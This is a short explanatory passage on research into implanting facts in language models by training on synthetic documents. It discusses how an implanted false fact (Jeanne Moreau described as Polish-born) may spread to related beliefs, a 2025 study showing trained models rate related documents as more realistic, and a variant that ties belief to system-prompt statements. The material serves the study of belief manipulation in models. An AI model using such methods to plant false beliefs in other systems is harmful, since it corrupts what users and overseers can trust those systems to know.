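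The documents, like a story added to an edit, probably determine much of what else changes. If an article falsely describes Jeanne Moreau as Polish-born and gives her a Polish teacher, the model may learn about the teacher too.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) measures how implanted facts affect a model's judgements about other texts. The original Llama model rated the training documents in many domains as highly synthetic, yet it adopted the facts after training on them. The trained models then rated documents on the same subject as more realistic than the original model had. Training therefore affected more than the stated fact, but these ratings don't measure whether facts about related people changed.

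A newer variant of this training aims to make the model's belief in a fact depend on whether the prompt states it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, each training document followed a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) that stated the document's fact. This worked better than prompting the original model, but when users pushed back over several turns, the model gave up the belief more easily than after ordinary document training. The comparison measured how firmly the model held the new fact, not whether its beliefs about other people stayed the same when the fact was in the prompt.
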